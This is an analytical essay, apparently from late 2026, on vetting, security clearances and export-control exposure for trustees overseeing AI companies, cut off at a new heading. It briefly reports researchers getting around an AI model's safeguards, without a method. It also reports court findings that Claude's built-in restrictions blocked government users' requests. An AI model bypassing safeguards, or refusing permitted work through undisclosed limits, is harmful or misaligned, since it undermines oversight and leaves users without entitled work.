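A single foreign trustee would most plausibly lead to relatively light security measures. The trustee would have no financial stake, so officials could use their separate list of measures for influence without ownership. These include passing a special board resolution, making named directors responsible for security, and separating the part of the company that does classified work. For a trustee from a friendly country, a resolution and the trustee's formal exclusion would probably be enough. A security control agreement becomes more likely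 if a foreign government or company has a right to nominate the trustee, or if the trustee also sits on the cleared company's board.

The position changes if foreign nationals become a majority of the trustees. If Anthropic's trust chooses directors by majority vote, three foreign trustees could choose them without an American vote. Officials might then want a special security agreement, which would conflict with the trust's right to elect a majority of the company's board. A proxy agreement would be worse for the trust, because government-approved people would cast its votes.

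A cleared company has to update the form after a significant change. It can usually keep its clearance while it negotiates remedies in good faith, but officials will invalidate the clearance if the company cannot or will not agree to any. A manager who disliked a foreign candidate could exaggerate this danger, so the trust should get advice from its own lawyer before it accepts that an appointment would make the company lose its classified work.

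### The British comparison

Britain puts less weight on citizenship. Its vetting system has no general nationality bar, though some posts are reserved for British nationals. It relies more on residence, and normally requires five years in the country for Security Check clearance and ten for Developed Vetting, the level for regular access to top secret material. The Ministry of Defence also looks at foreign ownership and control of firms that hold classified material on their own premises, long known as List X companies. It generally expects a British national on the board of such a firm to take responsibility for security.

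A foreign director who had lived in London for ten years could in principle get a high-level British clearance if the job required one, while a noncitizen who had lived in Washington for just as long could not get the American equivalent. The British approach deals more directly with the practical problem of checking a person's past, but an American AI company cannot choose it because American rules govern access to American secrets.

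### When showing technology to a trustee is an export

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls exports of technology with both civilian and military uses. "Technology" here means information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item. Under BIS regulations, releasing technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States counts as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. Lawyers call this a deemed export. A spoken briefing can be enough, so a company that briefs a French trustee in San Francisco could be exporting technology to France.

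The company needs a licence to share technology with a foreign trustee only if it would need one to send that technology to the trustee's country, according to BIS's guidelines for applicants. BIS's *Deemed Export FAQs* exempt US citizens, green card holders and certain refugees and people granted asylum. If a trustee has two foreign citizenships, BIS normally goes by the more recent one, so it would treat an Indian citizen who later also became British as British.

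The State Department's rules for military technology are stricter than the Commerce Department's. Releasing the technology to someone counts as an export to every country where that person has ever held citizenship or now holds permanent residency, according to Boston College's *Key Definitions*. Commerce would treat a trustee who was born in China and became Canadian as Canadian, but State would also treat them as Chinese. That could prevent the trustee from receiving the technology, because State's policy is to deny licences for Chinese nationals.

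Most of the information trustees need is unlikely to be controlled technology. A director's attendance record or a timeline of a security incident, for example, does not normally explain how to build a weapon. Papers on dangerous capabilities are more difficult. Just Security warns that testing a model's chemical, biological, nuclear or hacking abilities could release controlled information to whoever runs the test. Trustees don't run these tests, but they could receive the same information in an appendix that includes the model's answers.

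The company can often avoid needing a licence by giving a foreign trustee the scores, the method and any disagreements among the testers, but not the answers. That should be enough to judge whether the directors asked sensible questions. If the trustee needs controlled material, the company must apply for a licence for that individual, enclose a résumé and withhold the material until the government decides.

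Firms in other industries manage these risks with a technology control plan, a written procedure that sets out who may see what. BIS looks for security measures, personnel screening, training and self-evaluation in such a plan. AI companies that write one for their foreign staff should also cover trustees, who receive sensitive papers but don't appear in the personnel system.

Model weights are a smaller concern for trustees. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule put some weights on the control list, but the government never enforced it. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally rescinded the rule in November. The government had shown five months earlier that it could restrict a model without a general rule.

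### The June 2026 order against Anthropic

Amazon researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, as Anthropic acknowledged in a statement summarised by MLex (2026). This discovery led to the order that made Anthropic switch off Mythos 5 and Fable 5.

The two sides disagreed about how serious this was, and *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) presents both accounts. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said the method made a cyber weapon usable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described a narrow technique that had turned up a few minor software flaws, all of which were already known and that other public models could also find.

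The letter imposing the licence requirement reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models* reports that the department threatened to enforce the order with criminal charges.

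Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets the department impose a licence requirement on one company immediately and in private. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, later told a House committee that such letters do not need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, and that this one had not gone through interagency review (S&P Global, 2026).

#### Was using the model an export?

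The legal basis was doubtful. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two grounds in the letter: a power in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a rule about military-intelligence users in particular countries. The law firm found no precedent for using these grounds to require a licence for every foreign person worldwide.

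A further difficulty was that most users never receive the model. They send a question to Anthropic's computers and get an answer back. BIS had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if Commerce already had that power.

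Commerce's best reply is that a rival can distill a model by asking it huge numbers of questions and training its own model on the answers. If enough use lets someone copy a model's abilities, access starts to resemble a transfer of the technology. But Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the deemed export rule exempts finished programs even though people can, with difficulty, work backwards from them to the source code. The argument against Commerce looks stronger than this reply, at least for ordinary users. It is weaker for employees who handle the weights, which Rozenshtein considers the clearest fit for export control.

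Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23 to overturn the order. Commerce withdrew the controls a week later.

#### How it ended

Lutnick first eased the controls on June 26, in a second letter quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He removed the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and "Anthropic's foreign national employees". He kept the controls on Fable 5 and reserved the right to change the list at any time.

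On June 30 he withdrew the controls on both models. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes him saying that the withdrawal covered deemed exports. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) notes that Commerce could reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Kessler told the House committee in July that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

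#### What a similar order would do to a foreign trustee

Nothing suggests that the order affected a sitting trustee. If one had been a foreign national without a green card, that trustee could not have used either model and, to be safe, should not have watched a live demonstration. Losing that access for 18 days would have been tolerable, since trustees mostly rely on other people's tests.

Losing the test reports would have been more serious. The order covered the models themselves, so Anthropic could probably still have shown a foreign trustee a report on the Amazon technique, provided the report contained no technology under some other control. But a company lawyer facing a threat of criminal charges would have had good reason to withhold the report until someone was certain that sharing it was legal. Meanwhile, the company was deciding whether to fight the order and what to promise the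 government about future models, which are the kind of decisions trustees are supposed to advise on.

The second letter's exemption for Anthropic's foreign staff might not have covered a foreign trustee, because a trustee is not an employee. In that case, foreign engineers could have gone back to using Mythos 5 on June 26, while a foreign trustee would have had to wait another four days. If Commerce issues another such order, Anthropic should ask for an exemption that names trustees and directors as well as employees.

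### Should a mission-driven body have foreign trustees?

OpenAI and Anthropic both describe their missions as benefiting humanity, and most of humanity is not American. The June order cut off users around the world over a dispute between an American company and its government, and Sobhan reports that some European lawmakers called the power to do this a "kill switch". A foreign trustee might have insisted that the company consider those users when it negotiated. A body made up only of Americans is more likely to forget people outside the United States, though one foreign trustee cannot represent them all.

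A citizenship rule would also make it harder to find trustees with AI expertise. Just Security cites an estimate that roughly 70 percent of leading AI researchers based in the United States in 2023 were born or educated abroad. Many of them are now citizens or permanent residents, so the figure overstates how many candidates the rule would exclude. Still, if Anthropic's trust wanted to fill its gap in AI safety expertise, the rule would exclude some good candidates.

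Independence is a weaker argument for foreign trustees than it first appears. A foreign trustee has no American clearance for an agency to threaten, but the June letter showed that one department can restrict overnight what foreigners see. The trustee may also be close to another government. A former minister from an allied country, for example, could be less independent of state interests than an American professor who has never worked for a government.

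Pressure from a home government is the strongest reason for caution. A government can threaten a trustee's relatives, property or freedom to travel, and China's 2017 intelligence law requires its citizens to support the state's intelligence work. Americans with family abroad can face some of the same threats, so citizenship is only a rough guide to the risk. For some transfers of military technology, the State Department's rules allow companies to screen people for "substantive contacts" with certain countries, such as regular travel, continuing dealings with a government's agents or business ties. A trust could ask all candidates, American or foreign, about such contacts.

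Investigating someone's life abroad is also harder in some countries than in others. In narrow cases, the contractor rules let a company's senior leaders, other than its security officer, be citizens of a country that has a security agreement with the United States and vouches for them. Nothing comparable exists for an AI company's trustees, but a candidate who already holds a British or Canadian clearance has at least passed a serious investigation. A private firm could check much of the rest. It would be far less likely to get honest answers about a candidate who has spent a career in Russia or China, and a trust should be very reluctant to appoint such a person.

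It seems excessive to ban foreign trustees but unwise to ignore nationality. Anthropic's trust could reasonably appoint one foreign national from a country that has a security agreement with the United States, preferably a green card holder, and exclude that person from classified information. A second foreign trustee would be riskier than the five-seat total suggests, because with one seat vacant, as in November 2026, the two could together block the appointment of any new trustee.

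## Vetting unpaid and independent trustees without giving the government a hold on them

American trustees can get security clearances, but whoever controls a clearance gains some power over the trustee. The government can revoke the clearance, and the company's managers handle much of the process. A trust that wants cleared members therefore needs to know who nominates them, who sponsors, investigates and approves their clearances, who learns the result, and who can withdraw approval.

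### Nominating and sponsoring a trustee

Anthropic's trustees choose their own successors without needing government approval. The government could still influence the choice if the trust accepted only people who were likely to get a clearance. Trustees would probably avoid candidates with relatives in China or a history of drug use, because a refusal would be embarrassing and could waste months. The trust can limit this influence by choosing a candidate first and then asking whether that person needs a clearance.

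Sponsorship is harder because the contractor rules in the eCFR let a company request clearances only for its own employees and consultants, and only for as many as its contracts require. An Anthropic trustee is not an employee. A consultant must work under a contract, receive direct payment and give the company professional or technical help that requires classified information, so an unpaid trustee would not qualify. Anthropic pays its trustees for their time, but a paid trustee would still need a contract to help the company, which is an odd arrangement for someone meant to oversee it. The rules also treat consultants as the company's employees for security purposes.

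That leaves a few other routes:

- DCSA could decide that a trustee is one of the key management personnel who need clearances. The company would then have to submit the request, but it cannot choose this route for itself.
- The trust could seek a facility clearance of its own. It would need a sponsor and employees to serve as security officials, which is unrealistic for a handful of part-time trustees.
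- An agency could clear the trustee as its own consultant, under its own procedures. The company would play no part, but the agency could end the arrangement whenever it liked.
- The Department of Homeland Security has a separate programme for sharing classified information with people who protect critical infrastructure, and its secretary decides who takes part. This might suit a warning about an attack on model weights, though there is no public sign that anyone has used it for an AI company's trustees.

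OpenAI's position is simpler because most directors of its Foundation also sit on the company's board, and DCSA can deal with them in that role. A trustee of a separate trust generally needs an agency to sponsor them. This makes the clearance something of a favour, which officials are more likely to grant to trustees they get on with.

### Who sees the file and who can withdraw approval

A contractor's security officer reviews the clearance questionnaire to check that it is complete, and may not share the answers within the company or use them for anything else. Still, the officer works for the managers whom the trustee helps to oversee, so a trustee might reasonably hesitate to disclose debts or treatment for alcohol problems on the form. If an agency sponsors the trustee directly, its own staff can handle the form instead.

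Contractors must also report adverse information about their cleared employees, meaning anything that reflects badly on an employee's character or suggests the employee may not protect secrets. Contractors must not report rumours, but courts have protected them from defamation suits over reports that the rules require. The same duty probably covers cleared trustees, so executives would have to report on their own overseers. An executive with a grievance could report every small lapse, and the trustee would find it hard to sue.

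DCSA tells the company when it denies, suspends or revokes a clearance. The rules do not require anyone to tell the trust. Management could know about a trustee's clearance problem when the other trustees did not, and a hint to a journalist might be enough to force that trustee to resign. The trust should have a written agreement with the company about who will be told.

A company, like the government, can end a trustee's access, and it can do so without alleging misconduct by deciding that the person no longer needs it. An interim clearance gives a trustee even less protection, because the holder cannot appeal if officials withdraw it.

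The harm to a trustee's independence depends mostly on what else the trustee loses when a clearance is revoked. If the trust's rules require trustees to hold a clearance, an official who revokes one has in effect dismissed the trustee.

### The burden on a part-time trustee

A cleared trustee who works a few days a month has much the same reporting duties as a cleared full-time engineer. Under a government directive called SEAD 3, people with clearances must report foreign travel, close and continuing relationships with foreigners, arrests and serious money problems. Those with access to Top Secret information must also report things like foreign bank accounts and property. Some agencies may also require a polygraph test or a financial disclosure form.

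These duties would burden some trustees more than others. Buddy Shah, who runs an international health charity, might have to report many trips. Jacobin notes that Richard Fontaine is also North American executive director of the Trilateral Commission, a private organisation of politicians, executives and academics. Its members come mainly from Europe, East Asia and North America, so he could have many foreign contacts to consider.

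Under the standard nondisclosure agreement, a trustee's obligations to the government last for life unless officials release the trustee in writing. A trustee who resigned over something in a classified briefing could not publicly explain why, even decades later. People with access to intelligence information also sign an agreement to submit relevant writing for government review before publishing it. Ben Bernanke, who has written several books, might find this review burdensome even if it never led to any cuts.

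The government normally pays to investigate contractors' personnel, and the company pays for its own security staff. The trustee mainly gives up time, but may also need a lawyer if investigators raise a problem. Executive Order 12968 lets people hire a lawyer at their own expense when they contest a denial. If the company paid for the lawyer, the trustee would owe management a favour during a dispute with the government, so the trust should have its own budget for legal fees. The trust should also pay trustees for the hours they spend on forms and reports, or only people who can afford to work for nothing will accept the job.

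### Why a lost clearance is hard to contest

Thomas Egan worked as a labourer at a naval submarine facility. The Navy refused him a clearance because of his criminal convictions and past drinking, then dismissed him because his job required one. According to the Supreme Court's opinion in *Department of Navy v. Egan* (1988), he replied that he had paid his debt to society and had left out older convictions because he didn't think the form asked for them.

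The legal question in Fed Circuit Blog's *Department of the Navy v. Egan* was whether the board that hears federal employees' appeals could review the substance of the Navy's decision. The justices held that the board could check whether the Navy had followed the required procedures, but not whether Egan was a risk. They accepted that there is usually a presumption in favour of appeals, but wrote that it "runs aground when it encounters concerns of national security".

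Lower courts have applied the ruling to people outside government. In *Dorfmont v. Brown*, officials revoked a woman's clearance after a hearing and an internal appeal, and the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, would not review the merits. Calling the complaint procedural may not help either. In a case summarised in a Department of Justice brief, the court treated most of the due process claims as attacks on the merits.

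A trustee's best hope would be to argue that the government had violated the Constitution, for example by revoking a clearance to punish a public statement. It is unclear whether courts can hear such claims, a question that the Federation of American Scientists' *Security Clearance Denials and Constitutional Rights* called a recurring source of confusion in 2013. The scope of *Egan* is also open to argument. Fisher (2009), in *Judicial Interpretations of Egan*, points out that the case began as a question about what Congress had intended, though officials often cite it to support sweeping presidential powers.

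The government does sometimes revoke security clearances for political reasons. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to revoke the clearance of Chris Krebs, a former head of the federal cybersecurity agency who had defended the security of the 2020 election. The order also suspended clearances at Krebs's employer, SentinelOne, which he left a week later. A trustee might withstand a threat to their own clearance but give way if colleagues stood to lose theirs. Courts can sometimes intervene, as in December 2025, when a federal judge provisionally blocked the revocation of a clearance held by Mark Zaid, a lawyer who represents whistleblowers.

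Contractors' employees can also ask for written reasons, a hearing before an administrative judge and an appeal, all within the Pentagon. A trustee with a one-year term might leave office before the process finished.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The department that would normally clear Anthropic's trustees is a former customer of the company and has been its opponent in court since early 2026. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest account of how this happened. Anthropic's contracts could not show whether it ever had a facility clearance, but the order confirms that DCSA granted it one at the Top Secret level after 18 months of vetting. DCSA has therefore presumably decided whether the trustees count as key management personnel, but its decision is not public.

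In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace its limits on military use with a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the limits but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. He threatened to declare it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage government systems. He said he might instead use the Defense Production Act to force the company to supply its Claude models without the limits.

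Anthropic refused. On February 27 Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced that military contractors could no longer do any business with it. The formal designation followed within a week.

#### The government's case

The government's best argument is that the military can't rely on a supplier that decides which lawful uses to allow. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, says such a supplier leaves the Pentagon unsure whether an essential tool will work during an operation. He supported the government in court, but agrees that invoking national security should not end judicial review. Anthropic also trains some restrictions into Claude. Parloff (2026), in *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War*, describes a July hearing where the government's concerns included restrictions that the company might not have disclosed.

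In his memo justifying the designation, Under Secretary Emil Michael also wrote that the risk had risen because Anthropic was acting in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press" and because its leaders had questioned the use of Claude during a military operation. The questioning turned out to be a comment one executive made to a software supplier. Before the designation, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had told the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use.

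#### Two courts, two answers

On August 27 Judge Rita Lin, in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its speech and had denied it a fair chance to respond beforehand. The government no longer relied on its claim that Anthropic could interfere with Claude after delivery, so a lack of "trust" was almost its only remaining argument. Lin also doubted that officials feared sabotage. Just after the designation, Michael had emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. Lin accepted that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

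The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) reached the opposite result on September 25, when two of three judges upheld a parallel designation. They noted that Claude's restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked, and found ample support for the Pentagon's view that this was a security risk. In their view, the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic rejected an essential contract term, not because the company favoured more regulation of AI.

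The third judge, Karen Henderson, dissented. At the hearing in May, she had called Hegseth's decision a spectacular overreach, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed it as ongoing in mid-November.

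The judges were applying different laws. The law before Lin covers sabotage by "an adversary", while the law before the appeals court covers manipulation by "any person", which includes an American supplier with good intentions. Lin also reviewed Trump's order and Hegseth's ban on contractors doing business with Anthropic, both much harsher than a refusal to buy. But the courts also disagree about why the Pentagon acted, which the wording of the laws doesn't explain.

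#### What a cleared trustee would have faced

There is no public sign that anyone threatened a trustee's clearance during the dispute. Career officials make most clearance decisions under published guidelines, and they have no obvious interest in who sits on Anthropic's board. The danger comes from the rare cases in which senior politicians get involved, which are likely to be those where the trustees' independence matters most.

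Michael's memo is worrying because he treated questions from Anthropic's leaders as a security problem, and asking questions is a large part of a trustee's job. DCSA had cleared the company while both disputed limits were in force, but that good record did not protect it.

A trustee would also have had less chance in court than Anthropic, which got two full rulings within seven months of suing. *Egan* would probably have ended a trustee's case before any judge considered whether the government's reasons were sound. Trustees would have felt pressure from the market as well as from officials. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that the company warned investors of "significant reputational harm" regardless of how the litigation ends.

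### Overseers whom the government approves

Foreign-owned defence contractors are a precedent for giving the government a say over who governs a private company. Their proxy holders and outside directors must be cleared US citizens who live in the country and are completely disinterested, with no earlier involvement with the contractor, its affiliates or the foreign owner. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) may also consider how many other boards they sit on.

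Proxy holders can run a company without its foreign owner's consent, except on a few matters such as mergers, major asset sales and bankruptcy. However, the government approves them, and nobody expects them to resist it. This suits a contractor whose foreign owner is the suspected threat, but it is a bad fit for an AI trust, whose trustees may have to support a director whom the Pentagon dislikes.

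Two of the rules are still worth copying. The ban on earlier involvement would stop an AI company from placing its former executives or advisers on the body that oversees it. The second rule applies to companies with foreign owners, where the chair of the board's security committee must agree before management appoints or replaces the security officer. A trust could ask for the same right over whoever handles its members' files, so that managers could not give the job to an ally.

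In 2022 TikTok offered to apply this model to a consumer business by putting Americans' data under a separate US subsidiary whose security directors would need government approval. The plan would also have let the government suspend the app if TikTok broke the agreement. Officials rejected it, partly because they did not trust ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese parent, to comply.

In January 2026 a joint venture with a mostly American board took over protecting the data of TikTok's US users. The White House had said that ByteDance's representative would not sit on the board's security committee. TikTok's experience suggests that a company can offer the government a veto over its directors and still not be trusted. An AI company that made a similar offer might give up its trustees' independence and get little in return.

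### Five ways to vet a trustee

| Design | Who decides | Access to classified information | Who holds the personal file |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full clearance | The government | Yes, with a need to know | The government, after the company's security officer has reviewed the questionnaire |
| Government check that only advises | The trust | No | The government, which sends the trust a recommendation |
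| Private vetting run by the trust | The trust | No | An investigator hired by the trust |
| Outside panel | The trust, on the panel's advice | No | The panel |
| Choosing people already cleared | The trust chooses among people the government has approved | Only if someone sponsors them for a new need | The government |

**Full clearance** is the only design that gives a new trustee access to classified information, and it lets investigators use intelligence that private firms can't see. It also gives the government lasting power over the trustee, which is worth accepting only if the trustee has a real use for that access.

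An **advisory check** draws on the same intelligence as a security clearance but gives officials nothing to revoke later. It could, for example, warn the trust that a candidate's business partner works for a foreign spy agency. But officials may be unable to explain a warning, and few trustees would appoint someone after an unexplained "no" that might leak, so the advice could become a veto in practice. To limit this risk, the trust should ask only about links to foreign intelligence services, set a deadline and treat silence as no objection.

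With **private vetting**, the trust hires an investigator to check a candidate's identity, finances, business interests, litigation and foreign ties. Neither the government nor the company needs to see the report. The investigator will miss anything that only intelligence agencies know. The trustees might also go easy on a friend or use an old report against a colleague whose term is up for renewal.

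An outside panel would keep trustees from holding embarrassing files on one another. A retired judge, a former counterintelligence officer and an expert on charities could read the investigator's report and tell the trustees only about concerns that bear on the appointment. The trustees would still make the decision. The panel might become a target for spies, and its members would need vetting too. The trust should choose and pay them, and the company should have no right to dismiss them.

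Choosing trustees who already have clearances saves time, because agencies generally accept one another's investigations. But it may also give the government more power over them, because a consultant who needs a clearance to earn a living would suffer much more from losing it than an astronomer who got one only to serve on the trust.

Private vetting with an outside panel looks like the best choice for most trustees. An advisory check could supplement it for a candidate with extensive foreign ties, and one or two trustees might also need a clearance. Considering only people who already have a clearance seems the worst of the five options, because it limits the search to those whose careers have kept them close to the government.

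### Trustees with security careers

Jacob Davis made a related criticism in Jacobin in November 2026. He sees Fontaine's seat on the trust as a sign that Anthropic, the US national security establishment and effective altruism (a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good) are growing closer. He also argues that the choice of trustees shows what the company thinks humanity's interests are. Even without taking orders from anyone, a trustee who has spent years among security officials may find their arguments more natural than those of people who live under surveillance.

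Anthropic had given its general answer to doubts about the trustees in July, when it announced Bernanke's appointment and described them as experts in a wide range of areas who hold no equity and are independent of management and investors. That answers worries about money but not Davis's worry, which is about the state. Anthropic's defiance of the Pentagon in February, while Fontaine was a trustee, is a better reply. It is still weak evidence, because directors chosen by the trust were not yet a majority of the board and nobody has published what the trustees advised.

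The trust can reasonably want one trustee who can tell a serious threat from an exaggerated one. The case for several such trustees is weaker, because the trust could ask Anthropic's national security advisory council for help. Its members include David Cohen, who was twice deputy director of the CIA, according to Constantin. The trust should ask all candidates to declare recent work for security agencies and their contractors, whether or not they have a clearance, and keep people with close ties to them in a minority.

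### Minimum safeguards

A trust or foundation that allows any of its members to hold clearances should adopt at least these rules:

- Losing a clearance ends a trustee's access to classified information and nothing else. The trustee keeps the seat, the vote, any pay and all unclassified papers. The company should keep a draft exclusion resolution ready so that its board can act the same day. If the trustee also chairs a cleared company's board, someone else must take over as chair.
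- A clearance is never a condition of appointment or renewal.
- Trustees with clearances remain a minority, which means no more than two out of five or one out of four. Officials then cannot put pressure on a majority by threatening clearances.
- The security officer tells the trustee and one other member of the trust about a denial, suspension or revocation. Executives hear about it only if they need to act on it.
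- The trust pays for the trustee's lawyer, from money that the company has no power to withhold.
- A trustee who hears an official link a clearance to a vote, an appointment or a public statement reports it at once. Because the conversation might itself be classified, the trust should arrange in advance for a lawyer with a clearance who can receive the report.

Anthropic's trust should put these rules in the trust agreement, and the OpenAI Foundation should put them in its bylaws. A company could drop an informal policy during a dispute with the government, when the trustees would need it most.

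## Overseeing a company whose secrets some trustees may not see

A trustee without a clearance can keep a seat and a vote, but voting well became harder in 2026, when the government took a larger part in reviewing the most capable models before release. It keeps much of that review secret. A trustee could ignore a company's classified contracts and still understand the business when those contracts were a sideline. Now the government's test results for the company's main product may be secret, and a trustee who can't see them may still have to judge how the directors responded.

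### What is classified and what is only confidential

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on June 2, 2026. It gave agencies 60 days to build a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at hacking. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Agencies share these assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a company might get the full result, a short verdict or nothing.

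The order also directed agencies to design a voluntary framework with the developers. A company that takes part gives the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, under terms on confidentiality, insider risk and nondisclosure. The order does not classify this framework, but the White House has chosen not to publish it. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that the threshold for covered models is classified, while officials simply don't intend to "broadcast" the framework.

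*Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were among the companies that met at the White House in August and agreed to the arrangement. More than 25 organisations from the left and the right later asked the White House to publish it, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026). The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration has also declined to give key documents to a nonprofit that sued for them, despite an agreement in September.

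A company cannot show a classified result to an uncleared trustee, even if it wants to. If a result is only confidential, the restrictions come from nondisclosure terms the company agreed to, and the company can ask the government to list trustees among the people who may read the papers. If nobody asked, a manager can truthfully tell the trustees that the terms forbid showing them the papers.

| Material | Status | What an uncleared trustee could see |
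| --- | --- | --- |
| The government's hacking benchmark and its threshold | Classified | Nothing, unless an agency releases an unclassified version |
| A model's result on that benchmark | Probably classified, at least in detail | Perhaps a bare verdict, if the agency allows it |
| The voluntary framework | Unclassified but unpublished | Whatever the nondisclosure terms allow |
| The company's own tests of the same model | Sensitive company information | Everything that the company and the trustees have agreed to share |

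The terms may be strict. People briefed on the framework told reporters that employees would have limited access to a model during the review, and that the people running the review would store the model in a high-security environment and log who used it. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) doesn't specify whether these are the company's employees or the government's. A trustee seldom needs to use the model, but may well need a report from someone who did.

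The review may also be less voluntary than the order suggests. The order creates no licensing requirement, yet *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models, without naming its sources, the models or the companies. *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the NSA's deputy director did not say which companies take part either. If VandeHei's report is right, a month's delay to a launch could mean that the directors were careful or that the NSA objected when they were ready to go ahead, and a trustee deciding whether to keep those directors would want to know which.

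Trustees also have less public evidence to compare with what management tells them. The Commerce Department's testing centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, has stopped publishing its research. Two former officials said its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting to the White* (2026). Critics fear that officials could soften the findings to please the industry, while others think the new arrangement could bring the centre more influence and money. A month earlier, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report of a plan to move three senior officials to the White House.

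Secrecy about government testing is not entirely new. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that earlier testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency. But a trustee could still read what the centre chose to publish.

### The December statement on cryptography

On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies wrote in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that the weaknesses were no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer standards designed to resist quantum computers. They had reported the discoveries to the government and consulted it closely "on what to disclose and when". They restricted access to the findings,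 named no algorithms and withheld their methods and the exact dates.

According to VandeHei, the matter goes back to private conversations that began in the summer. He writes that the administration asked the companies to pause this work, partly because intelligence officials feared that China could steal it. He could not establish whether all the companies paused.

Neither company appears to have said whether it told its trustees, and the joint statement doesn't mention boards or trustees. Anthropic's practice of giving its trustees notice of launches might not have covered the discovery, because the models were unreleased. At OpenAI, the chair of the Safety and Security Committee should have received any papers on the subject that went to the company's directors, but that right wouldn't have helped if management gave the directors nothing.

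It is also unclear how much of this is classified. The companies describe restrictions they imposed themselves, which suggests the findings were sensitive company information, at least at first. The NSA's view of how an enemy could exploit the findings is much more likely to be classified, and its request for a pause might be too.

There was a good reason to tell very few people how the attacks work, since a leak could have helped attackers before anyone had time to switch to safer cryptography. That was a weaker reason to withhold the fact that there had been a serious discovery. A trustee who knew only that could have asked who had access, whether the company had tightened security around the models and how it planned to answer the government.

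### What a Delaware director may see

Directors have a far stronger legal claim to company information than trustees do. Anthropic and OpenAI Group are both Delaware corporations, and a dispute about hotels produced the clearest account of a Delaware director's rights to information.

Jason Kalisman was a director of Morgans Hotel Group and a founder of its largest common stockholder. In March 2013, after his firm said it would nominate its own candidates for the board, the other directors prepared a major deal without him. A company lawyer told him that no transaction was under consideration. Days later he received 11 documents totaling 385 pages for a board meeting the next afternoon. The other directors approved the deal over his objection.

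Kalisman sued, and the company tried to keep its lawyers' advice from him. In *Kalisman, et al. v. Friedman, et al* (Laster, 2013), the Court of Chancery ordered the company to hand over most of it. The judge described a director's right to information as "essentially unfettered" and held that a company cannot choose which directors receive what information. The other directors' fear that Kalisman would misuse the advice did not justify withholding it, though concrete evidence might have. The court later blocked the deal, and stockholders elected the whole rival slate, according to the law firm Wachtell Lipton.

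The judge recognised three limits on a director's access to privileged material, meaning confidential legal advice:

- A director may have agreed beforehand to receive less.
- The board may openly form a special committee, with the director's knowledge, and the committee can keep its communications with its own lawyers private.
- Once the director and the company have become clear opponents on a matter, the board can withhold legal advice about it.

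In a later case described by the National Law Review, the court gave a director most of what he wanted but protected a special committee's talks with its own lawyers. According to the law firm Morris James, the court in *Chammas v. NavLink* (2016) required directors to ask for specific records relevant to their duties. A director may also be able to obtain informal messages. Fox Rothschild's *Chancery Addresses Directors' Rights to Inspect Books and Records of Delaware Corporation* reports that in 2019 the court ordered Papa John's to give its founder, who was still on the board, text messages and emails from directors' personal accounts.

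### When the information is classified

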